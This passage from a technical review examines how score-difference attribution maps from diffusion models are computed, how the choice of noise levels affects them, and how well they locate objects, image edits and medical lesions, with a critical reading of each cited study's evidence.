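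A single noise level might do better if it were chosen separately for each photograph. Kong and colleagues note that the peaks can't be predicted, so their single level may have been far from the peak for many photographs.

### When a generated image commits to a class

As the noise decreases during generation, the image's class goes from uncertain to certain. Early on, a small disturbance can still turn what would have been a cat into a dog, but later it can only change details. Liu and colleagues call the period when the class becomes fixed the speciation window. They wanted to explain why, in DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, this window nearly coincides with the period when the network can't denoise a patch accurately without using distant parts of the image.

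They divide the image into a small patch $A$, a ring $B$ around it, and the remainder $C$. The conditional mutual information $I_t(A;C\mid B)$ measures how much information the remainder adds about the patch once the ring is known. If it is zero, the score in the patch depends only on the patch and the ring.

The influence of the label on the patch is the conditioning gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{cond}}(t)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\nabla_A \log p_t(x_t\mid c) - \nabla_A\log p_t(x_t)\big|^2$$

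where $\nabla_A$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels. This is the squared score difference in one region at one noise level, averaged over noisy images and their labels. Guidance can do little to change a region with a small conditioning gap.

To connect the label with distant context, Liu and colleagues assume that the label explains part of the dependence between distant regions. For example, stripes in one corner of a photograph make stripes in another corner more likely, because both may belong to a zebra. Someone who already knows that the picture shows a zebra learns less about one corner from the other. Formally, there must be a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and greater than 0, such that at every noise level

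$$I_t(A;C\mid B,c) \le (1-\kappa)\, I_t(A;C\mid B)$$

Labels that give the total number of objects, such as "exactly three dogs", violate this assumption. Seeing two dogs in one region means that only one remains for the others, so the label makes the regions more dependent. The assumption is more plausible for a label like "zebra".

Write $I_t(c;R)$ for the information about the label in region $R$ of the noisy image, and $I_0$ for the information in the clean image. The assumption then leads to two bounds:

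$$\kappa\, I_t(A;C\mid B) \le I_0(c;AB) - I_t(c;B), \qquad \kappa\, I_t(A;C\mid B) \le I_t(c;ABC)$$

At low noise, the ring alone still identifies the label about as well as the clean patch and ring together, so the right side of the first bound is small. At high noise, even the whole image contains little information about the label, so the right side of the second bound is small. Distant context can therefore matter only between the noise level where the ring starts to lose information about the label and the level where the whole image has lost it. Liu and colleagues define the speciation window by these two levels, and so prove that it contains the noise levels at which denoising needs distant context. The theorem doesn't establish where the conditioning gap peaks, although their argument about label gradients suggests that the peak lies in the same range.

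An indirect test of the assumption used Stable Diffusion 3 and 64 scenes, each described at three lengths. At every denoising step, the network ran normally and then with each image cell's attention to other image cells limited to a 15 by 15 neighbourhood. Both runs were done with the description and again with an empty prompt. The restriction changed the predictions less with the description than with the empty prompt. The average squared change was 20.7% smaller with descriptions of 5 words, 23.4% smaller with 15 to 17 words, and 24.4% smaller with 35 to 39 words.

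This agrees with the idea that a description replaces some of the information from distant regions. Most of the effect came from the first five words. But Liu and colleagues say the experiment doesn't directly establish their inequality, because limiting attention in a network trained without that limit doesn't produce the exact score of a patch and its surroundings.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, both periods shift towards pure noise as images get larger. Whether this narrows the relevant range depends on the scale used for noise. Handke and colleagues found that the transition in Gaussian mixtures sharpens with image size under one common noise schedule but not under another. Their formulas imply that the width of the transition, measured in log signal-to-noise ratio, stays about the same under both schedules, whatever the image size. Sampling evenly on that scale is therefore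 less likely to miss the transition than taking a few evenly spaced time steps.

### Small regions and whole objects

Liu and colleagues also tested how the size of the visible region affects the noise level at which the class is lost. They took one ImageNet photograph from each of 100 classes and used a classifier to choose a 64 by 64 pixel crop that showed the class well. They also used the full image and a 128 by 128 crop with the same centre as the smaller one. After enlarging the crops to 256 by 256 pixels, they added noise to each picture and used an unconditional diffusion model to reconstruct it. They then compared a second classifier's logits for the original and the reconstruction.

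The logits stayed similar at low noise, then quickly became unrelated as the noise increased. This happened first for the smallest crop, then for the larger crop, and last for the full image, which is the order the theory predicts. However, the enlarged crops are unlike the full photographs that the diffusion model was trained on, so poor reconstructions of unfamiliar images could also have caused the similarity to drop earlier.

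The effect can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian mixture. In an example with a 400-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch and an 80-pixel ring, the information that the patch adds to the ring alone peaks at $t \approx 0.88$, where the weight of the noise is about 7 times that of the image. The information it adds to all the other pixels peaks at $t \approx 0.94$, where the ratio is about 16. The peak therefore moves to a higher noise level when more of the image is visible.

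Liu and colleagues don't apply these results to attribution maps, so this is an inference. A distant bird covers few pixels, so moderate noise can hide it. Its map should depend mostly on lower noise levels, while the map for a dog that fills the frame should depend on higher ones. If an analyst compares the maps for "bird" and "dog" in the same photograph at a single noise level, the brighter map may belong to the object whose size suits that level.

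The informative noise levels also depend on context, because the network computes the score at every pixel from the whole noisy image. A visible runway can suggest an aeroplane after the noise has hidden the aeroplane itself. Cropping a photograph removes context, so the label becomes uncertain at lower noise, and the map of the crop is not equivalent to the corresponding part of the full photograph's map.

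### Choosing the levels in practice

Using a single fixed noise level takes the least computation. *Watch Your Steps* (Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses one to find the part of a photograph that an instruction such as "make him old" should change. The method adds 80% of the noise to the photograph, runs the editing model InstructPix2Pix once with the instruction and once with an empty one, and takes the absolute difference between the two noise predictions. It then limits outliers, rescales the map from 0 to 1, and applies a threshold.

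A map from a single noise level takes two network runs, while one that combines many levels takes 100 or more. But the same level has to suit every photograph and instruction, and the resulting map is not an estimate of information. The chosen level may not transfer to ordinary text-to-image models either. InstructPix2Pix receives the clean photograph as an additional input in both runs, so it can still locate the man's face when the noisy image barely shows it. Stable Diffusion would have only the noisy image and the prompt.

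Another option is to average over the early steps of a generation run. *Early Timestep Zero-Shot Candidate Selection for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) does this to choose between several attempts at the same edit, each starting from different random noise. Its method, ELECT, averages the difference maps over the attempts and over the first 20 of 100 denoising steps. ELECT uses the result to identify the background, estimates how much each attempt will alter the background, and finishes only the attempt with the lowest estimate.

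The maps are averaged over steps because, even with the same model, the main editing region appeared within a few steps for some images and took 10 to 20 steps for others. After 20 steps, the maps concentrated on edges and other fine detail, much as Kong and colleagues' maps became sparse at low noise. Averaging the early steps was more reliable across images than using any one of them, but it leaves out the fine detail from later steps.

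Choosing an attempt requires a lower noise level than finding the editing region. For most models, the choice became stable after about 30 steps, and one model needed at least 40. In the main comparison, ELECT ran 11 attempts for 40 steps each and finished one, using the same 500 steps as five complete attempts. With InstructPix2Pix, the mean squared change to the background was 0.0248 for a single attempt, 0.0146 for the best of five complete attempts, and 0.0127 for ELECT. ELECT chose from more attempts with the same computation, so its improvement over five complete attempts doesn't show that early maps are more accurate than late ones.

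The information estimators need the whole range of noise levels. Kong and colleagues covered it with bell-shaped sampling, a form of importance sampling. About half of the levels they drew fall in the middle third of the range, between log signal-to-noise ratios of −1 and 3, and levels at the ends are about 5.5 times less likely to be drawn than those at the centre. This reduces random error if the largest contributions to the estimate are near the centre.

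Importance sampling helped only slightly on ARO, the caption-matching benchmark. Compared with sampling all noise levels equally often, it raised accuracy from 68.5% to 69.1% for relations between objects and by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on the other three tests. Repeating the estimates with different random seeds on 1,000 examples per test gave standard errors of 0.5 to 2.9 points, so gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance with that many examples.

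Kong and colleagues derived the sampling distribution from the model's noise schedule, so it is centred on the midpoint of the available range, not on the peak measured for a given photograph. If a small object's peak lies near the low-noise end, the sum will depend on a few samples with large weights, and the map will be noisier. An analyst could first run the model at a few widely spaced noise levels to find the photograph's peak, then draw most of the remaining samples near it. This estimates the same integral as long as the weights match the new distribution and every level can still be selected.

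## How well do the maps locate objects, edits and lesions?

Suitable noise levels make a map cleaner, but a clean map can still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers check a map's accuracy by comparing it with outlines people have drawn around objects or lesions, or by using it to edit images and judging the results. The main tests date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores describe older models.

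### Objects in everyday photographs

Kong and colleagues tested whether their maps could locate the object a word names. They used COCO photographs, which come with captions and hand-drawn outlines, and kept an object only if a caption mentioned it. This left 6,927 image–caption pairs covering 79 categories. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each photograph with the full caption and again with the object's name removed from the caption, to measure the name's conditional information.

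To turn the heat maps into outlines, they rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above a threshold. They used the same threshold for all images, choosing the one that gave the highest mean overlap. Because they chose it on the same images they scored, the results are somewhat optimistic for every method.

The table shows the mean overlap with the hand-drawn outlines, measured as before.

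| Method | 1 step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image marked | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Conditional information | 21.7% | 32.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% |
| Attention (DAAM) | 37.9% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| Attention + information | 38.0% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 42.8% |

Marking the whole image gives an overlap equal to the object's share of the image, so the average object covered about 15% of its photograph. Conditional information scored much higher than this baseline, but slightly lower than attention. The standard errors are about 0.3 percentage points, so the 1.7-point gap at 200 steps is unlikely to be chance. They also imply that the overlap varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of over 20 points.

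The attention maps come from DAAM, short for "diffusion attentive attribution maps", a method that Raphael Tang and colleagues introduced in 2022. DAAM sums the attention weights for one word over denoising steps and over Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the prompt. The low-resolution layers capture the object's general shape, and the higher-resolution layers capture details. Kong and colleagues suggest that DAAM scores higher because it combines the two, whereas conditional information concentrates on details specific to the object.

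According to the experimental settings, the "attention + information" map comes from DAAM's attention weights. The program collected them while the network denoised copies of the photograph at the noise levels that the information estimator uses. Despite its name, the map is not an average of the attention and information maps. The program received the object's name but not the shortened caption that conditional information requires. The improvement from 35.4% to 42.8% therefore seems to come from giving the attention layers better noisy images, not from adding a score difference.

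The improvement may occur because the information estimator always adds fresh noise to the original photograph. By contrast, the ordinary DAAM run goes through a sequence of steps, so an error at one step can affect the next. Averaging attention maps and score-difference maps might also help because they highlight different parts of an object, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The scoring method puts conditional information at a disadvantage. If an elephant's eye has a value of 1 after rescaling and its flank 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 keeps the eye and discards the flank. Stable Diffusion's grid also limits accuracy for small objects. A bird 40 pixels wide covers about five cells in each direction. If the map extends half a cell too far on every side, it covers 36 cells instead of 25, and the overlap is only 69%.

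The choice of reference condition can also lower the score. In the "turboprop" example, the conditional map misses a clearly visible aeroplane. Kong and colleagues didn't score the maps made with an empty prompt against the outlines, so it is unclear which reference condition works better overall.

They also made maps for other kinds of words, including verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, using ten examples of each. Maps with an empty prompt as the reference seemed to pick out relevant details better than attention did, especially for adjectives and adverbs. They judged this by eye because even a human annotator would struggle to decide which pixels belong to such a word.

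### Pairs of words in generated images

In images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, Zawar and colleagues mapped where two words share information, contribute it separately, or provide more together. The paper's main text supports the maps with selected examples and gives no overlap scores.

Some examples, drawn from a set of 242 prompts, use words with several meanings. For "bowl", the synergy maps with "ceramic" and with "game" highlighted the regions where the second word determined which kind of bowl to draw. When a prompt used "mole" to mean a spy, the model drew the animal despite the context words "coworker" and "searching", and the synergy with those words was low. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned how the words fit together. To show that low synergy identifies such failures reliably, they would need to report how often it occurs in successful and unsuccessful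 images across the whole set.

Other prompts named two similar things, such as a cat and an elephant. The model sometimes fused them into one animal, or drew only one of the two things, as it did for "pizza" and "sandwich". The redundancy maps were bright over the resulting object, which Zawar and colleagues interpret as the model confusing the two concepts. But a redundancy map can be just the information map of the more common word, as in the "bed" and "mattress" example. We would then expect the object to be bright whether or not the model confused the words.

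The maps of unique information are easier to interpret. In an image that mixed a hair dryer with a toothbrush, the map for "toothbrush" highlighted the bristles. In one that mixed a bear with another subject, the map for "bear" highlighted the bear, especially its face. When redundancy equals the information in the more common word, the unique information in the rarer word is its own information minus that of the common word. Subtracting the common word's ordinary map from the rarer word's removes the parts that both words help to predict, so it makes sense that distinctive features remain. The same formula gives the more common word no unique information anywhere, even if the image contains a feature that only this word describes.

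Zawar and colleagues also extended their bias test to ethnicity, using 188 occupations and four ethnic groups. The whole-image redundancy between "athlete" and "Black" was 0.321, compared with 0.132 to 0.167 for the other groups. But averaged over all occupations, "Black" had the lowest redundancy, at 0.133, and "Caucasian" had the highest, at 0.255. They interpret the low average as a bias against generating Black people. However, BERT's word probabilities also affect these averages, and "black" is a common word for a colour, so they don't isolate what the image model has learned.

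### Where an edit may change a photograph

Image editors often change more than the user asked for. One remedy is a mask, which marks the pixels the editor may change. *DiffEdit* (Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues, 2022) edits an image to match a new description while changing as little of it as possible. The user supplies a new caption, or a pair of captions such as "a bowl of fruits" and "a basket of fruits".

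DiffEdit finds the region to edit by comparing the noise predictions for the two captions. The predictions should differ around the bowl and agree on the table, which doesn't need to change. DiffEdit thresholds the difference to get a mask. The reference condition is the caption of the original photograph, so the score difference is the gradient of the log odds between the two captions. Within the mask, DiffEdit starts from a noisy encoding of the original image, which helps to preserve its content.

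The conference version, *DiffEdit* (2023), reports state-of-the-art editing on ImageNet, along with tests on COCO photographs and generated images. These tests measure the whole editing system, so the results depend on both the quality of the mask and how well the model fills the masked region.

Mirzaei and colleagues adapted the idea to editing instructions in *Watch Your Steps*. They take the difference map described earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and set the mask $M$ to 1 wherever the map reaches a threshold, usually between 0.4 and 0.6, and to 0 elsewhere. At each denoising step, the program combines the edited image $\tilde x_{t-1}$ with a noisy copy of the original:

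$$x_{t-1} = M\,\tilde x_{t-1} + (1-M)\,(a_{t-1}x_0 + s_{t-1}e)$$

The method discards the editor's changes outside the mask at every step. Because rescaling always sets the largest difference to 1, some pixels pass the threshold even when the instruction is irrelevant to the photograph, so the mask alone can't show that nothing needs to change.

The evaluation used 5,000 images from the InstructPix2Pix dataset. CLIP, a model that compares images and text, measured how similar each edited image was to the original and whether it had changed in the direction the captions described. When the edits matched the captions about equally well, the masked edits stayed closer to the originals than those from InstructPix2Pix alone, DiffEdit, or SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and denoises it with a new caption. Raising the threshold preserved more of the image, but raising it too far made the edit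 fail.

DiffEdit often failed to make the requested changes in this test. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this partly to poor masks, because the captions were more complex than the simple descriptions that suit DiffEdit. But the comparison also favours their method, which uses InstructPix2Pix, a model that was trained on the same kind of images and instructions as those in the test, while DiffEdit uses Stable Diffusion.

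They also edited three-dimensional scenes that a neural network had reconstructed from photographs taken at different angles. Each photograph has its own difference map, and the maps can disagree slightly. Training a single three-dimensional map on all of them averages out some of these errors. Across 14 edits, they compared the method with Instruct-NeRF2NeRF, an editor for such scenes that doesn't use masks. The masks raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the original and edited views from 28.70 to 31.01, where a higher value means less changed. The edited views matched the target caption almost equally well, scoring 0.2673 with masks and 0.2683 without.

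Any mask that protects part of the image tends to make the result more like the original, so the first improvement doesn't show that the mask was in the right place. The nearly unchanged match with the caption is better evidence, because a mask that missed the relevant region would have blocked the edit. Neither number measures how accurately the mask followed the object's outline.

Mirzaei and colleagues give two examples of failure. The instruction "change to a rosé" was supposed to affect only the drinks, but InstructPix2Pix also turned the field and a person's hair pink, and the difference map highlighted those areas too. The map accurately showed what the instruction changed in the model's prediction, but the model had interpreted the instruction wrongly. For "add a cat", the photograph contained no cat to locate and had no single correct place for one. The map didn't indicate a definite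 position, and the editor replaced a person and a dog with cats.

*InstructEdit* (2023) reports better masks than DiffEdit's for edits to one part of an object or to one of several objects. *Towards Efficient Diffusion-Based Image Editing with Instant Attention Masks* (2024) describes DiffEdit's mask generation and editing as slow and takes its masks from cross-attention instead.

The 2025 method ELECT still used differences between noise predictions to identify the background. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attention and the network's internal features. It works with Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, newer editors that process the original and edited images together. Attention to the relevant words gives a rough mask. The method then averages the internal features inside and outside this mask, and assigns each image cell to the average its features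 more closely resemble.

To add an object, as in "add a cat", He and colleagues take the mask from the image being generated, where the new object is beginning to form. To remove an object, they take the mask from the original image, and to replace one, they combine both masks. They compared the masks with outlines produced by SAM 3, a separate segmentation model, and found that internal features generally gave a better overlap than attention alone.

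On a benchmark of 572 photographs, He and colleagues' masks raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score for preserving unrelated content from 90.14 to 94.37. Its score for following instructions changed little, from 70.80 to 71.15. As in *Watch Your Steps*, the program restores a noisy version of the original outside the mask, but only at three of the 28 denoising steps. He and colleagues didn't test a mask made from noise differences, so their results don't show whether such a mask would work better in these editors.

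### Tumours, kidneys and skin lesions

Outlining a tumour on a scan takes much longer than recording whether the scan contains one, so weakly supervised segmentation tries to learn the outlines from these yes-or-no labels. In *Conditional Diffusion Models for Weakly Supervised Medical Image Segmentation*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on scans labelled by whether they contained the target, and used the effect of changing the label to locate the target.

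The network converts each label into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $f_1$ be the embedding for "tumour" and $f_0$ the one for "no tumour". Starting from the same noisy scan, the program denoises one copy with $f_1$ and another with a mixture that is 95% $f_1$ and 5% $f_0$. It subtracts the second copy from the first after each step, divides by the size of the change in the label, and adds up the results:

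$$A = \sum_t \frac{x_{t-1} - x'_{t-1}}{1-\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.95$$

This approximates the derivative of the denoised scan with respect to the label. The first step is a score difference up to a known factor, because both copies start from the same noisy image:

$$x_{t-1} - x'_{t-1} = \left(s_{t-1} - \frac{a_{t-1}s_t}{a_t}\right)\Delta\hat e$$

After that, the two copies are slightly different images, so the differences at later steps also include the effects of earlier changes. The mixed embedding is not a label from the training data, so the model's prediction with it doesn't correspond to the conditional score for any particular group of scans.

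Hu and colleagues change the label only slightly because switching it completely to "no tumour" may also alter healthy tissue. In their tests, larger changes added more noise to the background, while a very small change made the two predictions almost identical. They run only ten steps because errors build up in the background over too many steps.

The tests used two sets of magnetic resonance scans. BraTS contains 2,000 brain scans, which supplied 193,905 two-dimensional slices for training and 5,802 slices with tumours for testing. CHAOS contains 20 abdominal scans, in which the target was the kidneys. The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

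One baseline was Grad-CAM, a method for explaining classifiers. It weights the classifier's internal feature maps by the gradient of the chosen class's output and adds them up. Hu and colleagues also tested three variants of this approach and an earlier diffusion method, CG-Diff, which uses a classifier to turn the scan into a healthy one and then compares the result with the original.

| Method | Dice, brain tumours | Dice, kidneys | Time on BraTS |
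|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.235 | 0.105 | 3.79 s |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.281 | 0.147 | 3.59 s |
| ScoreCAM | 0.303 | 0.135 | 27.0 s |
| LayerCAM | 0.276 | 0.194 | 4.07 s |
| CG-Diff | 0.456 | 0.235 | 116 s |
| Label derivative | 0.525 | 0.263 | 1.61 s |
| Label derivative with classifier | 0.563 | 0.311 | 2.78 s |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.31 s |

The label derivative alone had more than twice Grad-CAM's Dice score on both datasets. Its advantage over CG-Diff was smaller and less certain. On brain tumours, the scores differed by 0.069, with standard deviations of 0.057 and 0.043 over four repetitions. Adding the gradient of a separate classifier gave the best result among methods that did not use outlines, but that version no longer measures only what the diffusion model has learned about the label.

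The method was also faster than the other methods that didn't train on outlines, although the times for Grad-CAM and its variants include extra processing to reduce noise. Without that processing, Grad-CAM took 0.031 seconds but was much less accurate. The label derivative needs less annotation than the network trained on outlines, but that network was far more accurate than any of the other methods.

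The brain test included only slices that contained a tumour, so it shows how well the method locates a tumour known to be present, but not what it highlights in a healthy slice. For the kidney test, Hu and colleagues also removed slices in which the target covered less than 5% of the image, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method locates small targets.

They suggest that the kidney scores were lower because the dataset was small and its slices varied in appearance. The label may be another reason. Slices that contain kidneys also tend to show certain neighbouring organs, so the label carries information about those organs too. A correct score difference can therefore highlight them, even though the outline contains only the kidneys.

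*DiffSeg* (Shuai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct difference to find skin lesions. The network predicts the noise in the same image twice, once with the label "healthy" and once with "unhealthy". The program takes the absolute difference between the two predictions and applies a threshold to get a mask. It repeats this at ten noise levels, then refines and combines the masks with an algorithm that favours classifying neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same way.

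Shuai and colleagues present the variation among the ten masks as a way to show ambiguous boundaries. Areas that appear in every mask are more certain, while those in only some may need a doctor's attention. However, masks from different noise levels can also differ because each level responds to features of a different size.

The training data included lesion outlines, although the paper describes the method as weakly supervised. The researchers created examples of healthy skin by using the outlines to remove lesions from images of diseased skin. This gave the model information about where the lesions were, beyond the labels "healthy" and "unhealthy". The results are therefore not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, whose model trained without outlines.

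The experiment used images from ISIC 2018, a skin-lesion segmentation challenge, with 2,500 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. DiffSeg had a Dice score of 0.864. The baselines were U-Net, a standard segmentation network, and three variants of it, which scored between 0.838 and 0.860. However, DiffSeg's Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Kong and colleagues used, was 0.735, and three of the four baselines scored higher, up to 0.749. Shuai and colleagues didn't compare the method with Grad-CAM.

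These two scores for DiffSeg also appear inconsistent. For a single image, a Dice score of $D$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $D/(2-D)$, so an average Dice score of 0.864 requires an average Jaccard index of at least 0.76 if both describe the same masks. The reported values must come from different calculations or contain an error, so the small lead in Dice score is weak evidence that DiffSeg outperforms the baselines.

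### What overlap with an outline measures

Overlap is a sensible measure for editing and segmentation, where the goal is to find the outline, but it can give the wrong map a higher score when the goal is to explain a model. Suppose an elephant covers 25% of a photograph, and the diffusion model associates the word "elephant" mainly with the face, which is a fifth of the elephant's area. A map that highlights only the face describes the model accurately but has an overlap of 20% with the elephant. Marking the entire photograph gives 25%, and marking the whole elephant gives 100%, even though the model associates the word only weakly with most of those pixels.

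Grad-CAM's low Dice scores are ambiguous in the same way. A classifier may need only part of a tumour to detect it, and a map of that part would outline the tumour poorly but could still explain the classifier's decision well. The comparison by Hu and colleagues shows which maps are better for segmentation, but it doesn't establish which describe their own models more faithfully.

A high overlap can be misleading too. Photographers tend to place their subjects near the centre, so a fixed central patch would often overlap the object without using the photograph at all. The class template in the score difference could raise the overlap in a similar way. Comparison with the simplest baseline in the COCO test, which marks the whole image, doesn't rule this out. A stronger baseline would be the average map for the same class, computed from other photographs.

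Another option is to measure how much of a map's total value lies inside the outline, as Murphy and Shrestha did for classifiers. A map that highlighted only the elephant's face would then score 100%. But this measure would still penalize a map for highlighting informative context outside the outline, such as an aeroplane's vapour trail.

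## When do the maps mislead?

A direct way to test a map is to remove a word from the prompt, regenerate the image, and see which pixels change. If the map predicts the word's effect, the pixels with high values in the map should change the most. Kong and colleagues ran this test and found only a weak relationship. Some of the mismatch comes from how diffusion models generate images. Maps can also mislead when the learned scores contain errors, or when the reader misunderstands what a gradient measures, even if the gradient is exact.

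### Taking a word out of the prompt

Each trial began with a COCO photograph and its caption. Kong and colleagues used a version of the diffusion process with no random steps, which can run in both directions. Running it towards higher noise turns the photograph into Gaussian noise, and running it back with the same caption recovers the photograph. With a 100-step solver, the recovered image was almost always very close to the original, so a large change under a different caption was unlikely to be a reconstruction error.

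They then ran the process back from the same noise array with one word removed from the caption. They measured the change as the L2 distance between the two images, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. They compared this change with the word's conditional information and with DAAM's attention to the word. The table gives the Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

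| Comparison | Conditional information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Total map value and total change, across images | 0.34 ± 0.010 | 0.24 ± 0.011 |
| Map value and change at each pixel, averaged over images | 0.27 ± 0.002 | 0.21 ± 0.002 |

Information was a better predictor than attention in both comparisons, but neither was good. Information's correlation of 0.34 means that a straight-line prediction from the map's total accounts for about 12% of the variation in how much the images changed, compared with about 6% for attention.

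Information's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. The test used COCO100-IT, a small set of photographs. If the set contains 100 examples, as its name suggests, the choice of photographs alone gives each image-level correlation a standard error of about 0.09. The much smaller ranges in the table probably reflect a narrower source of variation, such as repeated runs.

The pixel-level average hides large differences between images. In one example, the change stayed in one area, and the correlations were 0.73 for information and 0.77 for attention. In another, a one-word change altered the whole picture, and the correlations were 0.25 for information and −0.21 for attention.

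Attention to a word can highlight an object even when the word makes no difference to the image. Conditional information can be a better guide to the word's effect. For example, one photograph shows a woman in a hospital, and its caption includes the word "bed". Removing "bed" had no effect on the image, because the rest of the caption already implies a bed. The word's low conditional information correctly predicted this.

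Kong and colleagues also swapped words for similar ones, such as "dog" for "cat", "bear" for "elephant" and "person" for "clown". Typically, the parts of the image related to the word changed and much of the other detail survived, although the model seemed to ignore some swaps. They present these swaps as examples, and the correlations in the table are for omitted words.

### Why low values predict more than high ones

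Kong and colleagues found that removing a word with a lot of conditional information could change parts of the image that the map had left dark. Removing words with little conditional information generally had little effect.

To see why, compare the two generation runs. Let $F(x, t, c)$ be the rate at which the sampler changes a noisy image $x$ under the prompt $c$. The original run passes through noisy images $x_t$ with the full prompt $c$, and the new run passes through $y_t$ with the shortened prompt $c'$. The gap between them, $y_t - x_t$, changes at the rate

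$$\frac{d(y_t - x_t)}{dt} = \big[F(x_t,t,c') - F(x_t,t,c)\big] + \big[F(y_t,t,c') - F(x_t,t,c')\big]$$

The first bracket compares two prompts on the same noisy image, so it is a score difference times a known factor. The second compares two noisy images under the same prompt and shows how the network responds to changes that have already happened. A score-difference map contains only the first bracket.

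Both runs start from the same noise, so the second bracket begins at zero. If the first bracket stays near zero, the runs remain close unless the network greatly magnifies tiny differences. This is why a low value predicts little change.

If the first bracket is large, the images diverge and the second bracket starts to matter. In the dog photograph, removing "dog" might turn the dark patch into a tree stump at an early step. Later predictions depend on the stump, so they might add fallen leaves to parts of the lawn where the map was dark. Kong and colleagues give the same explanation, that generation is iterative and a small change in the first step can alter the whole image.

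The rule about low values is only approximate. The map averages over fresh noisy copies of the photograph, but a generation run follows a single path, and a word could matter on that path without mattering for most noisy copies. The published correlations don't test the rule directly. If words with high information only sometimes change the image, the correlation will be low even if words with low information never do. A better test would set a threshold for "low" and count how often words below it change the image.

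Masked editors such as the one in *Watch Your Steps* restore the original image outside the mask, so changes inside the mask can't spread. A successful masked edit therefore doesn't show that the attribution map would predict the effect of the same edit without a mask.

### Small differences between large scores

A map can also be wrong because the network's scores are wrong. Write $e_c$ and $e_u$ for the errors in the learned conditional and unconditional scores. Then

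$$\text{learned difference} = \text{true difference} + (e_c - e_u)$$

Suppose the true scores at a pixel are 10.0 with the prompt and 9.8 without it, so the true difference is 0.2. An error of 1% in each score is about 0.1. The errors cancel if both scores are too high by 0.1, but if one is too high and the other too low, the map shows either 0.4 or zero. The map is then off by 100%, even though each score is off by only about 1%.

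Some errors probably cancel in the difference, because the same network makes both predictions from the same noisy image. But the usual training loss doesn't require this, since it compares each prediction only with the true noise. Training also includes far fewer examples without a label than with one, since a typical label drop rate is 0.1, and a rare label may appear in even fewer.

Kong and colleagues expect reasonable estimates because neural networks are good at regression. They add that developers weight the noise levels differently during training, but that this shouldn't matter much for a sufficiently flexible network because the best prediction at one level doesn't depend on the others. A network with limited capacity may still be less accurate at levels with little weight, which could add errors to the map even if the model generates good images.

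### Errors that generated images can hide

Good images might seem to show that a model's scores are accurate. But Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, study a kind of error that can leave the generated images unaffected. They split each score error into two parts:

$$e = v + w, \qquad \nabla\cdot(p_t\, w) = 0$$

The gradient part $v$ moves probability from some noisy images to others. The part $w$ circulates probability without changing the density, because as much flows into each region as flows out. It can change which image a given noise array becomes, but not how common each kind of image is.

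A two-pixel example shows how this could mislead an analyst. Suppose the noisy values of both pixels follow a standard Gaussian distribution whatever the label, so that the true score difference is zero. The learned unconditional score is exact, but the conditional one has the error

$$w = \tfrac12(-x_2,\; x_1)$$

This error moves noisy images in circles around the origin. The Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so ordinary conditional sampling still produces the right distribution. But at the noisy image (2, 0), the map is (0, 1), so the second pixel looks important even though neither pixel depends on the label. The training loss penalizes this error, but measures based only on generated images, such as FID, can't detect it.

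Guidance can expose the error. Guided sampling produces a density that differs from both the conditional and the unconditional ones, and under this new density the same circulation can move probability. Luo and colleagues call this guidance-induced error activation. Let $\gamma$ be the guidance scale, where 0 is unconditional sampling and 1 is ordinary conditional sampling. One term in their formula for the activated error is

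$$\gamma(1-\gamma)\,(w_c - w_u)\cdot\Delta\,\text{score}$$

where $w_c$ and $w_u$ are the circulating errors in the two scores. The factor $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ is zero without guidance, −0.75 at a scale of 1.5, and −48.75 at a scale of 7.5. A second term depends on how the guided density differs from the one that the combined scores would suggest. The two terms can cancel, so the total does not have to grow steadily with the scale.

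For a class of Gaussian mixtures with chosen errors, Luo and colleagues prove that activated errors eventually account for almost all of the divergence between guided sampling with learned scores and guided sampling with exact scores. Their controlled experiments with Gaussian and Gamma mixtures support the theory. They also propose filtering the circulating part out of each score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, filtering seemed to preserve object structure under strong guidance, but the evidence is visual inspection of images.

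The paper is about sampling, so its implications for attribution are inferences. A score-difference map contains the full difference $w_c - w_u$, with or without guidance. Good unguided images are therefore weak evidence that a map is free of this error. Distorted images at strong guidance may be a warning sign, although guidance can also distort images when the scores are exact. Filtering would only partly help, because it leaves the gradient errors $v$ in place.

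An analyst could check for some of these errors with a few extra network runs. In the gradient of a real classifier, a slight change to pixel 1 has the same effect on the entry for pixel 2, in size and sign, as the same change to pixel 2 has on the entry for pixel 1. In the example above, the effects are +½ and −½. A large asymmetry shows that the learned difference is not the gradient of any classifier, but the check misses errors that are themselves gradients.

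### Errors near the boundary between classes

Zhao and Schwing question an assumption in the derivation of classifier guidance. The gradient identity doesn't depend on that assumption, because it follows from Bayes' rule alone. But their results with trained models are a reason to doubt learned scores.

Zhao and Schwing's experiments also suggest that those scores might be least reliable near the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. With one-dimensional data, both kinds of guidance pushed samples away from this boundary. Zhao and Schwing argue that examples from different classes mix there, which makes the effect of the label hard to learn.

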